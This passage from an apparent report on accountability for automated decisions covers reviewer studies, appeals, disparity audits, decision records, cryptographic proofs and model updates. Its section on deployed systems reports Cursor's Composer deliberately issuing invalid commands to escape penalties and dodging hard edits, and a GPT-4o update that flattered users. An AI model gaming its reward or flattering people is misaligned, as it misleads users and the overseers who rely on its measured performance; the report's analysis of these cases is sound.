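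Both systems showed an explanation based on LIME that graded each characteristic with plus and minus signs. The generic system could openly mark an applicant down for being a woman. The researchers had warned the professionals that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals followed it as readily as the fair system.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. Both AI groups saw explanations, so the experiment cannot establish whether the explanations helped or hurt. It does show that people's choices still reflected the gender penalty even though they were shown it and warned about it.

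The professionals often went against the system's recommendations. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendations. A biased system can therefore change the overall pattern of decisions even when people often disagree with it.

Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 participants, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system. They said they rarely found out whether their decisions had turned out well, which makes it hard to learn when to trust a system.

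### Trust and the wish to appeal

For people on the receiving end, there is good evidence that explanations make decisions more acceptable. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and the rest received no explanation. A press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (November 2026), gives the average answers on seven-point scales:

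| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal stayed above the scale's midpoint of 4. Participants were also answering about an imagined case, and people who face real costs and deadlines may behave differently. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, similarly found that public authorities' decisions seemed fairer when the authorities gave reasons.

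The press release presents people's lower desire to appeal as good news for courts. For the people involved, the benefit depends on which appeals they drop. An explanation can save the loser the cost of a hopeless appeal against a correct ruling, but it may also lead someone to accept a wrong ruling that an appeal could have corrected. The press release does not compare correct rulings with incorrect ones, so its results do not show whether explanations improved people's judgement or only made them more likely to accept a ruling.

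Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. A courteous explanation could produce that feeling without accurately describing how the system decided. An agency that starts sending better letters may receive fewer appeals while making just as many mistakes, so it should not treat the drop as evidence that its decisions are accurate.

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, write that letting people contest a ruling helps to correct errors and respects the dignity of the person who has to live with the result. Someone who understands a ruling and freely decides not to appeal keeps both benefits, but someone loses them if a reassuring but unfaithful account of the ruling persuades them to give up.

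A better test would give some people a decision based on a wrong record, such as one that includes a namesake's debt, and measure how many find the mistake and get it corrected. Such evidence is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's July 2026 review, *AI and justice*, found no study of the effects on individuals whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system.

### What lawyers found missing

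*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked legal experts whether technical explanations would help a rejected loan applicant use their rights under the GDPR. The researchers approached about thirty specialists, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts acted as a bank's internal legal adviser and examined explanations of loan refusals by a model trained on German credit data. Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual refusal.

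| Explanation | What some experts found useful | What they found missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the whole model | Little | Anything about this customer |
| SHAP for one refusal | Where to inquire further | Plain text, and more about the individual factors |
| Counterfactual examples | Checking that the bank had the right data; improving a later application | How the method chose the examples; a way to assess discrimination |
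| Rules for refusal and approval | A fairly clear account, for some | The effect of changes other than the one suggested |

Most importantly, the explanations did not justify the decisions. A chart can show that a short credit history lowered the score, but not why the bank may count that against someone or whether doing so is lawful. One expert said the explanations mostly lacked the arguments a person would want to make. The experts also wanted plain language, with a short explanation first and more detail on request.

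The experts slightly favoured counterfactual examples for contesting a refusal but considered them inadequate for checking whether it was lawful. This is relevant to the CJEU's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a counterfactual explanation might be enough. Such an explanation would be of little use to someone who accepts that the file is correct but objects to the bank's use of length of residence.

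One expert thought that customers could contest a decision even without understanding the explanation, because it at least showed them where to ask questions. The experts' answers hardly differed between a customer the model had rightly refused and one it had wrongly refused. Similar answers make sense for a disclosure standard, because a bank does not know in advance which refusals are mistakes. But the experts were a small, selected group who judged four methods in one invented case, and they did not try to win a challenge with the explanations.

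### Whether human review is a safeguard

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people cannot do what the policies require. It also argues that the policies give false reassurance, which leads agencies to adopt faulty systems and can shift blame onto the employee who was supposed to catch the errors. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review.

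TechDispatch (2025), a bulletin from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists several assumptions it considers mistaken, including that reviewers have the authority to decide, that they have suitable means to override the system, and that explanations improve oversight. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticizes the debate for concentrating on the official and argues that we should also ask whether the person affected still has room to understand and question the decision.

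Defenders reply that some tasks need a person. A case study of lending by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, calls human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. A loan officer can consider evidence that was not in the model's data, such as a new job contract. *Better together* also gives accountability and empathy as reasons to keep people involved. These are good reasons to have a person hear appeals, but they do not show that the same person will notice a faulty score among hundreds of routine files.

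Another reply is that reviewers fail because of the conditions organisations make them work under. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real oversight. Reviewers must know that they may override the system, train on cases known to be wrong, and see the system's confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding must also not harm their careers, which is hard to guarantee where managers count files per hour. The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The Los Angeles results make time and checklists look important, but Worledge and colleagues did not vary either of them, and the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment was not enough by itself.

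Fear of blame may also discourage overrides. In two survey experiments on three representative US samples, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy found no support for the expected patterns of blame, whether a judge agreed or disagreed with an algorithm. This gives some reassurance about the public's reaction, but a junior employee is more likely to worry about how a manager will react.

A complete absence of human intervention can be damning, as in the Dutch regulator's finding against Uber, and operators often cite overrides as proof that their reviewers are independent. But the number of overrides does not measure how many errors the reviewers corrected. Suppose a lender's system refuses 1,000 people and 50 of the refusals are wrong. If reviewers overrule 40% of the wrong refusals and 30% of the correct ones, roughly the rates in the car-price experiment without explanations, they will reverse 305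 decisions. Only 20 of those reversals will be corrections, and 30 wrong refusals will remain.

The lender could measure both rates by slipping files with known answers into its reviewers' normal workload. The result would not hold indefinitely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson (2018), who found that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. Updating the system can also change the result. Bansal and colleagues found in 2019 that an update could improve an AI's accuracy but make its users' decisions less accurate, because it introduced errors in cases where they had learned to trust the AI.

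## Audits, records and cryptographic proofs

An auditor can compare many decisions to check whether a system refuses one group much more often than another, which a reviewer who handles one file at a time cannot see. The auditor can also examine the system itself. How much the auditor can establish depends on access, which the operator usually controls.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
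|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether changing an input changes the output | Why it does, and how often this affects real applicants |
| Outcome data | Approval rates by group, and repayment among approved borrowers | The ground of any one refusal, and whether refused people would have repaid |
| The model, its training data and its logs | Which version decided, what it computed and what data it learned from | Whether the policy is lawful, and anything nobody recorded |

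Queries alone can reveal unequal treatment. In 1991 Ian Ayres reported that car dealers gave women and members of minorities worse prices than white men who used the same negotiating strategy. Kroll, Huey and colleagues cite this study in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) as an example of auditing from outside, but they consider such testing the least powerful way to examine a computer system. They also describe an experiment by Datta and colleagues in which web users saw different job advertisements when their gender was changed. The experiment could not identify the reason or show that the result would hold beyond its own data. An auditor who only sends queries also cannot be sure that the operator's customers get the same version of the system.

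An auditor with the fullest access can rerun individual decisions and trace errors back to the training data. Auditing a model that learned from data requires more than its source code. Kroll and colleagues point out that the code shows how the model learned, but the rule it learned is in the weights.

### Working a disparity test

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. It approves 600 from the first group and 450 from the second, so the approval rates are 60% and 45%. The usual measure divides the lower rate by the higher one:

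impact ratio = 45% / 60% = 0.75

Under the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines on hiring, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact on the group with the lower rate. The second group would need an approval rate of 48%, or 30 more approvals, to reach 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

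The ratio does not reflect how many people applied. Twelve approvals out of 20 in one group and nine out of 20 in the other also give 0.75, but a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 80% of the other, the ratio is 0.84 and the lender passes, although it refuses the second group four times as often.

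A low ratio describes a pattern across many decisions, which can have several causes. If 40% of the first group and 55% of the second have both an unpaid debt and a short residence, the example lender's approval rates are 60% and 45%. Every refusal then rests on the same two facts, and moving an applicant from one group to the other would not change the score. The ratio is a good reason to ask whether the lender should count short residence at all, but it does not explain why the lender refused any particular person.

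If the lender had refused the second group at the first group's rate, it would have turned down 400 people in that group instead of 550. Even if an unlawful rule caused all 150 extra refusals, nobody could tell from the approval rates which applicants were affected. To find out whether they were among the 150, an applicant needs someone to rerun their file without the rule.

A ratio of 1 can also hide unequal treatment. If the second group's files were better on average, a lender could take ten points off the score of everyone in that group and still approve both groups at the same rate.

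### The legal weight of a low ratio

On April 22, 2026, the US CFPB published a rule that removed every reference to discrimination by effect from Regulation B. The rule took effect on July 21, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the statute. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that mortgage lenders can still face claims of discrimination by effect under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws are unaffected. A ratio of 0.75 therefore carries less legal risk on credit cards than on mortgages.

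Hiring law is moving in the same direction. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's approach to unequal effects, including the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, is unconstitutional. The EEOC plans to rescind those guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. On December 8 the commission voted 2-1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, as NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports. Experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep testing for disparities.

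### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City requires disparity tests for some hiring software. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

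Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers a few months after enforcement began. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could measure how many employers visibly complied but not how many broke the law. An employer with no visible audit or notice might not use such a tool, might consider its tool outside the definition, might have emailed its notices, or might have hidden the audit in an obscure part of its website. Some may also have completed an audit and withheld it on legal advice, because a low ratio could help someone sue them.

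Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, because an audit reports many ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%.

Missing data made many of the ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 60% of the most successful group and 480 of the 1,000 applicants known to belong to another group, which gives a ratio of 0.8. A further 250 applicants did not state their group. If all of them belonged to the second group, its selection rate could be anywhere between

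480 / 1,250 = 38.4% and (480 + 250) / 1,250 = 58.4%

The ratio could then be as low as 0.64 or as high as 0.97. When Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The calculation assumes that the missing applicants all come from one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

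The audits had other weaknesses:

- Auditors may pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions.
- About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of real applications, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the scores at random.
- For tools that score candidates, the audit compares how many people in each group scored above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top few percent.
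- The audits did not identify the version of the tool, so a change in its ratios from one year to the next was hard to interpret.

Some of these problems come from limited access. Most employers rent their tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither they nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's training data and internal systems. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

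In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law over its first two years, and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. This comparison does not cover employers that published no audit.

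The hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints. As long as most test complaints are misdirected, a low number of real ones is poor evidence that employers are complying. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells audits under the law, so it has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

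### Audits and registers of government systems

A public audit office can often examine a government system that outsiders know nothing about. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports problems including weak control over how the algorithms performed, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. Three of the nine met every basic requirement. Nine systems are too few to estimate the failure rate across the whole government. In response to the audit, the responsible minister promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings.

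Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). They reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, only 5% of which appeared in the public Algorithm Register. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. Many of the systems were still experiments, which may explain some of the gaps.

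An impact assessment is a written account of whom a system might harm, how likely the harm is and what the operator will do about it. The Court of Audit found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. An auditor who relies on the operator's classification could therefore overlook the systems that most need checking.

New York City has similar gaps in oversight of its own agencies. A 2026 follow-up by the state comptroller found no complete inventory of the city's AI tools and no formal process for public complaints (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. The city says it documented a record number of tools in its March 2026 report. The city was due to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June, but by late summer it had announced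 little beyond a budget for six positions.

A refused applicant can learn from a register entry that a system exists and whom to ask about it. When most systems are missing from the register, the lack of an entry is very little evidence that no system exists. Entries can also omit the details needed to check a decision. New York State requires yearly disclosures about certain hiring tools, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 402-A*. The disclosures must describe each tool, its purpose and the date its use began, as far as feasible, but need not give its version.

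An impact assessment can be useful in a lawsuit because it records which risks an organisation recognised and when. If a lender's assessment warned that counting short residence against applicants would exclude recent immigrants, the lender would have difficulty claiming later that it had not foreseen this. But the assessment would not show whether short residence affected the decision on a particular applicant.

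### What it takes to rerun a decision

Rerunning a decision requires a record of everything that could have affected the result.

| Record | What it must include |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The exact values the system used, including facts from outside databases and any stored memory it consulted |
| Version | A working copy of the weights, code and instructions |
| Settings | The threshold, and any options that affect the output |
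| Random seed | The number from which the system derived its random choices |
| Human actions | Who changed an input or overrode a result, when and why |

The recorded input values must be the ones the system used. If a lender refuses an applicant in March and requests the credit file again in May, the bureau may return a corrected file, which would hide the error that caused the refusal. After Equifax's server fault, a lender that had stored only an applicant's move-in date, and not the length of residence the server calculated from it, could not have reproduced the wrong score.

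Some automated systems make random choices, as language models often do when they pick the next word. Software can usually calculate these choices from one recorded number, called the seed, instead of using true randomness. Anyone who has the seed can then repeat them. Kroll and colleagues recommend redesigning decision software to work this way. The same seed can still give a different answer if the result also depends on something the seed doesn't control, such as how busy the computer was.

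An operator could also try many seeds and keep the one that produced the answer it wanted. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues suggest combining several numbers to make the seed. For example, the applicant could write a random number on the form, and the lender could combine that number with one it had fixed in advance and an identifier unique to the applicant. The lender could not then choose the seed after seeing the application.

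If rerunning the March version on our applicant's stored file gives 30 again, that confirms what the model computed. If it gives 55, some part of the record is wrong or missing, and the lender has to explain the difference. The rerun leaves out human actions, so only a separate record would show whether an employee entered the debt by hand or overruled an approval.

### Proving that a fixed rule made the decision

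An operator could alter its records before showing them to an auditor. It may also refuse to disclose its rule, as SAS did in Houston. Kroll and colleagues propose a way to deal with both problems. Their aim is procedural regularity, meaning that the operator made each decision under an "announced set of rules consistently applied in each case".

The method starts with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Software combines a file with a secret key and calculates a short code. The code reveals nothing about the file, but anyone who later receives both the file and the key can confirm that they match it. It is practically impossible to find a different file that also matches. The example lender could use commitments as follows:

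1. In January, it fixes its scoring rule, calculates a commitment to the rule, *A*, and publishes *A* somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. In March, it receives the application and calculates a commitment to the applicant's data, *B*.
3. It runs the rule and calculates a commitment to the outcome, *C*.
4. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in *A*, applied to the data in *B*, gives the outcome in *C*.
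5. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rule, the data or the outcome.
6. If the applicant sues, a court can order the lender to hand over the rule, the data and the keys, and can check that they match the published codes.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. In the systems described here, software turns the calculation into a large set of equations and runs a test on them that a false result would almost certainly fail.

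Commitments would be weaker without the proof. The lender could seal a meaningless file in January or lose the key before the trial. A court would then know that the lender had misbehaved and might presume the worst, but it would not know which rule had produced the refusal. The proof rules out a meaningless file from the start, because the lender cannot produce a valid proof without a working rule.

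If the lender retrained the model in April, it could not claim to have used the new version in March, because the new version would not match *A*. Using the same *A* for every applicant also proves that they were all judged by the same rule. A proof can also show that the rule has a particular property, for instance that an applicant's score would have been the same with a different gender on the file.

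*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the approach outside automated decisions, to secret surveillance. In its design, judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to their surveillance actions and prove that they followed the rules, without alerting the people under investigation.

### Costs and model sizes in 2025 and 2026

Proving a calculation takes far more work than doing it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, with a lighter protocol. The zkLLM figures are for Llama-2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters:

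| | zkLLM | Lighter protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 388.3 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds, plus 0.007 for each value it opens |
| Time to check it | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |

At zkLLM's speed, proving 1,000 loan decisions one after another would take about four and a half days if each needed one run of the model. The lighter protocol saves time by committing to the whole calculation and then revealing only the values along a path through the network. Those values include some of the model's weights, which may be unacceptable to a company that treats them as trade secrets. A single check could also miss an error outside that path.

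Dividing the work can also save time. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer of a language model, so many machines can work at once. The checker compares the commitment to the weights with the model's announced identity. Each layer's proof takes about 6.9 KB for models up to 768 numbers wide, which is much narrower than Llama-2-7B, at 4,096.

The largest model among these projects is DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework for it in which proof size and checking time stay constant regardless of model size. This helps applicants and regulators, who only check proofs, but the operator still has to produce them.

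A proof that a model ran correctly does not show how the operator trained it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses this with proofs of training, for models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers estimated its efficiency by timing individual operations on artificial data and adding up the results. They used one text of 512 tokens at a time, whereas real training uses far more. Other users' jobs on the same machines sometimes slowed the work up to 70-fold.

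A credit scorecard performs far fewer calculations than any of these models, so proofs for ordinary scoring systems should take much less computation. A lender that uses a scorecard may find it harder to commit to every step that affects the outcome than to compute the proof. For example, a proof that covered only Earnest's risk score would have left out its green-card rule.

### Correct proofs of bad decisions

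A proof shows which rule ran, but the rule can still be unfair, inaccurate or unlawful. The Australian government could have published a commitment to its income-averaging rule in 2015 and proved that every Robodebt demand followed it, but the debts would still have had no legal basis. Kroll and colleagues accept this limit and treat the quality of the rule as a separate problem.

In Arkansas, cryptographic proofs would have revealed the coding errors if the state had committed to the algorithm's published design, because the faulty software could not have produced valid proofs for the people it handled wrongly. If the state had committed to the software itself, the errors would have been part of the rule being checked, and every proof would have passed.

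The input data can also be wrong. If the unpaid debt belongs to someone else with the applicant's name, the lender can still prove that its committed rule gave the committed file a score of 30, although the applicant should have scored 70. The applicant could discover the mistake only by seeing the data in *B*.

Proofs would have been more useful to the Houston teachers. SAS could have committed to its secret code and the district's data, then proved that this code and data produced each score. The teachers would still have needed to check the data, including other teachers' data that affected their scores.

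The method takes more computation when a model is updated often. *zkLLMPoT* relies on calculating the commitment to a model's weights once, at release, and reusing it in later audits. A lender whose model learned from each application would need to calculate a new commitment after every update.

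## How deployed systems change and how change is detected

At least one company already updates a widely used model several times a day. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes software for programmers, described how it retrains Composer, a language model that edits code and runs commands, on its users' reactions. Few companies have described their updates in this much detail. Composer makes no decisions about people's rights or loans, and programmers can undo its edits, but the problems that arose with it could also arise in a system that scores loan applicants.

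### A new coding model every five hours

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards and penalties.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The company runs the new version through its tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant losses of ability.
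5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because this kind of training works best on data from the version being trained. Data from earlier versions makes it more likely that training will push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The company gives no margins of error, but with so many users, chance is probably a smaller concern than whether the measures reflect quality. An edit can stay in the code because nobody has noticed that it is wrong.

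The model also learned two unwanted habits. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer could avoid a penalty by issuing one on a task it was likely to fail. It learned to do this deliberately, and kept doing it until Cursor started counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to avoid difficult edits by asking questions. Asking for clarification is often sensible, but the reward didn't penalize the model for code it didn't write, so the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

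A lender could create the same incentive by accident. If training penalises a model for every default but never for refusing someone who would have repaid, the model can always avoid a penalty by refusing. Approvals could then fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the applicants.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a built-in defence against exploits, because it is harder to fool real users than to game a benchmark, and each exploit reveals a flaw to fix. This is plausible for code, where the user usually responds within an hour, but much less so for credit, where the refused applicant cannot see what the model did and the lender never finds out that it lost a good customer.

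Rewards can also set a decision threshold without anyone writing one down. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain this with an earlier Cursor product, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

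0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so training favours suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Changing the two rewards to 0.6 and −0.4 would raise the bar to 40%. An auditor who looked for a threshold in the settings would find none, so the record of a version trained like this needs to include its reward rule. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them 28% more often.

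SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, now announces that Cursor has become Grok Build but still describes releasing improved versions several times a day.

### Where else models learn in use

Cursor's approach remains unusual. S&P Global (2026) wrote in February that most generative AI systems in use still keep their weights fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the experimental models that do learn continually as nowhere near the scale of a consumer product.

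Forms of learning that leave a model's weights unchanged are spreading faster than those that update them. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups focused mainly on continual learning, a term it uses broadly enough to include stored memories and rewritten instructions. Those changes are cheaper and easier to undo than changes to the weights. Updating the weights also risks losing abilities and leaking private information. Gradient Flow expects weight updates to catch on first in high-volume work with clear feedback, a description that fits Cursor much better than it fits lending.

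Manufacturers are also early users of continual learning. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that the German company MVTec has added it to its image-inspection software. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual-learning methods on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, though they were tested only on past data and not in a system in service. One reason for using such methods is that machines produce too much sensor data to keep. If a lender discarded its training data for the same reason, its model would be much harder to audit.

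At least one system that affected people's rights, the Dutch childcare-benefits model, had what Amnesty International calls "self-learning elements". That phrase can mean anything from occasional retraining to continual learning.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

An update can pass all its developer's tests and still be bad. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that agreed with users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

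OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good. It later called this decision wrong. The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

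| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | The company concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the model's instructions late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | It starts restoring the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |

Someone who used GPT-4o that week could have received answers from the earlier version, the update, or the update with new instructions, all under the same model name. On Thursday and again on Monday, no one could have told from the date alone which version had answered, because OpenAI was moving users from one version to another. If a benefits office had used GPT-4o to assess letters that week, it would have needed a record of the version behind each assessment. OpenAI admitted that its release notes had not included enough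 information about the changes.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

In Amsterdam, a model's measured bias changed between its last test and live use, although the model itself stayed the same. The city wanted software called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. It used a readable type of model with 15 inputs, left out gender and nationality, and sent applicants who scored above 0.56 for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses several versions, using results that the city calculated from its confidential records.

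The city chose to measure bias by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. In a trial on applications from 2021 and 2022, which had no consequences for the applicants, the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

Developers then reweighted the training data so that past cases in which a non-Western applicant had warranted investigation counted for less, and similar cases with Western applicants counted for more. After retraining, most of the gap disappeared. The Dutch Algorithm Register entry for the pilot listed equal treatment among the system's advantages and referred to the city's bias analysis.

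The city used the reweighted model on live applications from June to August 2023, and bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the pilot in November.

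Lighthouse Reports could not determine the cause. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants, so the threshold was probably too low. A low threshold would explain the excess flags but not which groups received them. Chance may also have contributed, since the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). If a system wrongly flagged 12.2% of 800 women and 10% of 800 men, the relative gap would also be 22%. Two groups of that size with the same true rate would differ by at least that much about one time in six.

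Whatever the cause, the earlier bias test did not reliably predict bias in live use, so an applicant flagged in July 2023 could not have relied on it. When the city reran the tests, it also failed to reproduce part of its analysis, including the original split between training and test data.

The process remained biased after the pilot stopped. According to the city's figures, caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that going back to relying on caseworkers was itself a decision with biased results.

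### What a lender never finds out

Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations, so the city had no comparable findings about people nobody had investigated. Lenders have a similar gap, because they learn whether approved applicants repay but never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Each version of the model therefore helps determine which data will train the next one.

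A lending model that is too harsh on some group is much harder to correct than one that is too generous. Defaults will show that the model is too generous, but a lender that refuses the group collects no repayment records from it and has no reason to change its estimate. The refusals can then continue through many rounds of retraining.

In the applicant pool described earlier, the example lender refuses 5 of every 100 applicants, the ones with both problems. When the lender retrains on its own borrowers, it has records for the other 95 and none for these 5. Approved applicants lose 10 points for a short residence and 20 for a debt, so a new model that adds the two losses would give someone with both problems a score of 50, just enough for approval. That model would drop the extra 20-point penalty, and a more cautious one might keep it, but neither would have new evidence about people like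 our applicant.

Composer's broken commands were a feedback problem of this kind. While Cursor discarded sessions with broken commands, the model could keep its likely failures out of training by issuing such commands. Training a lending model similarly ignores refused applications.

One remedy is to approve a small random sample of the people the model would refuse and see who repays. The lender accepts some extra defaults but gets evidence it cannot get from its existing borrowers. If an applicant contests a refusal, records from this sample would be much stronger evidence that the model is too strict than any explanation of the score.

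### How long it takes to notice a change

Operators look for drift by comparing recent data with data from a reference period and raising an alarm when the difference exceeds a set limit. How soon they can detect drift depends on which data they compare.

| What the lender watches | When the data arrive | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' files | At once | A change in who applies |
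| Scores and approvals | At once | A change in the model or in who applies |
| Repayments | Months or years later | Scores that no longer match the risk |

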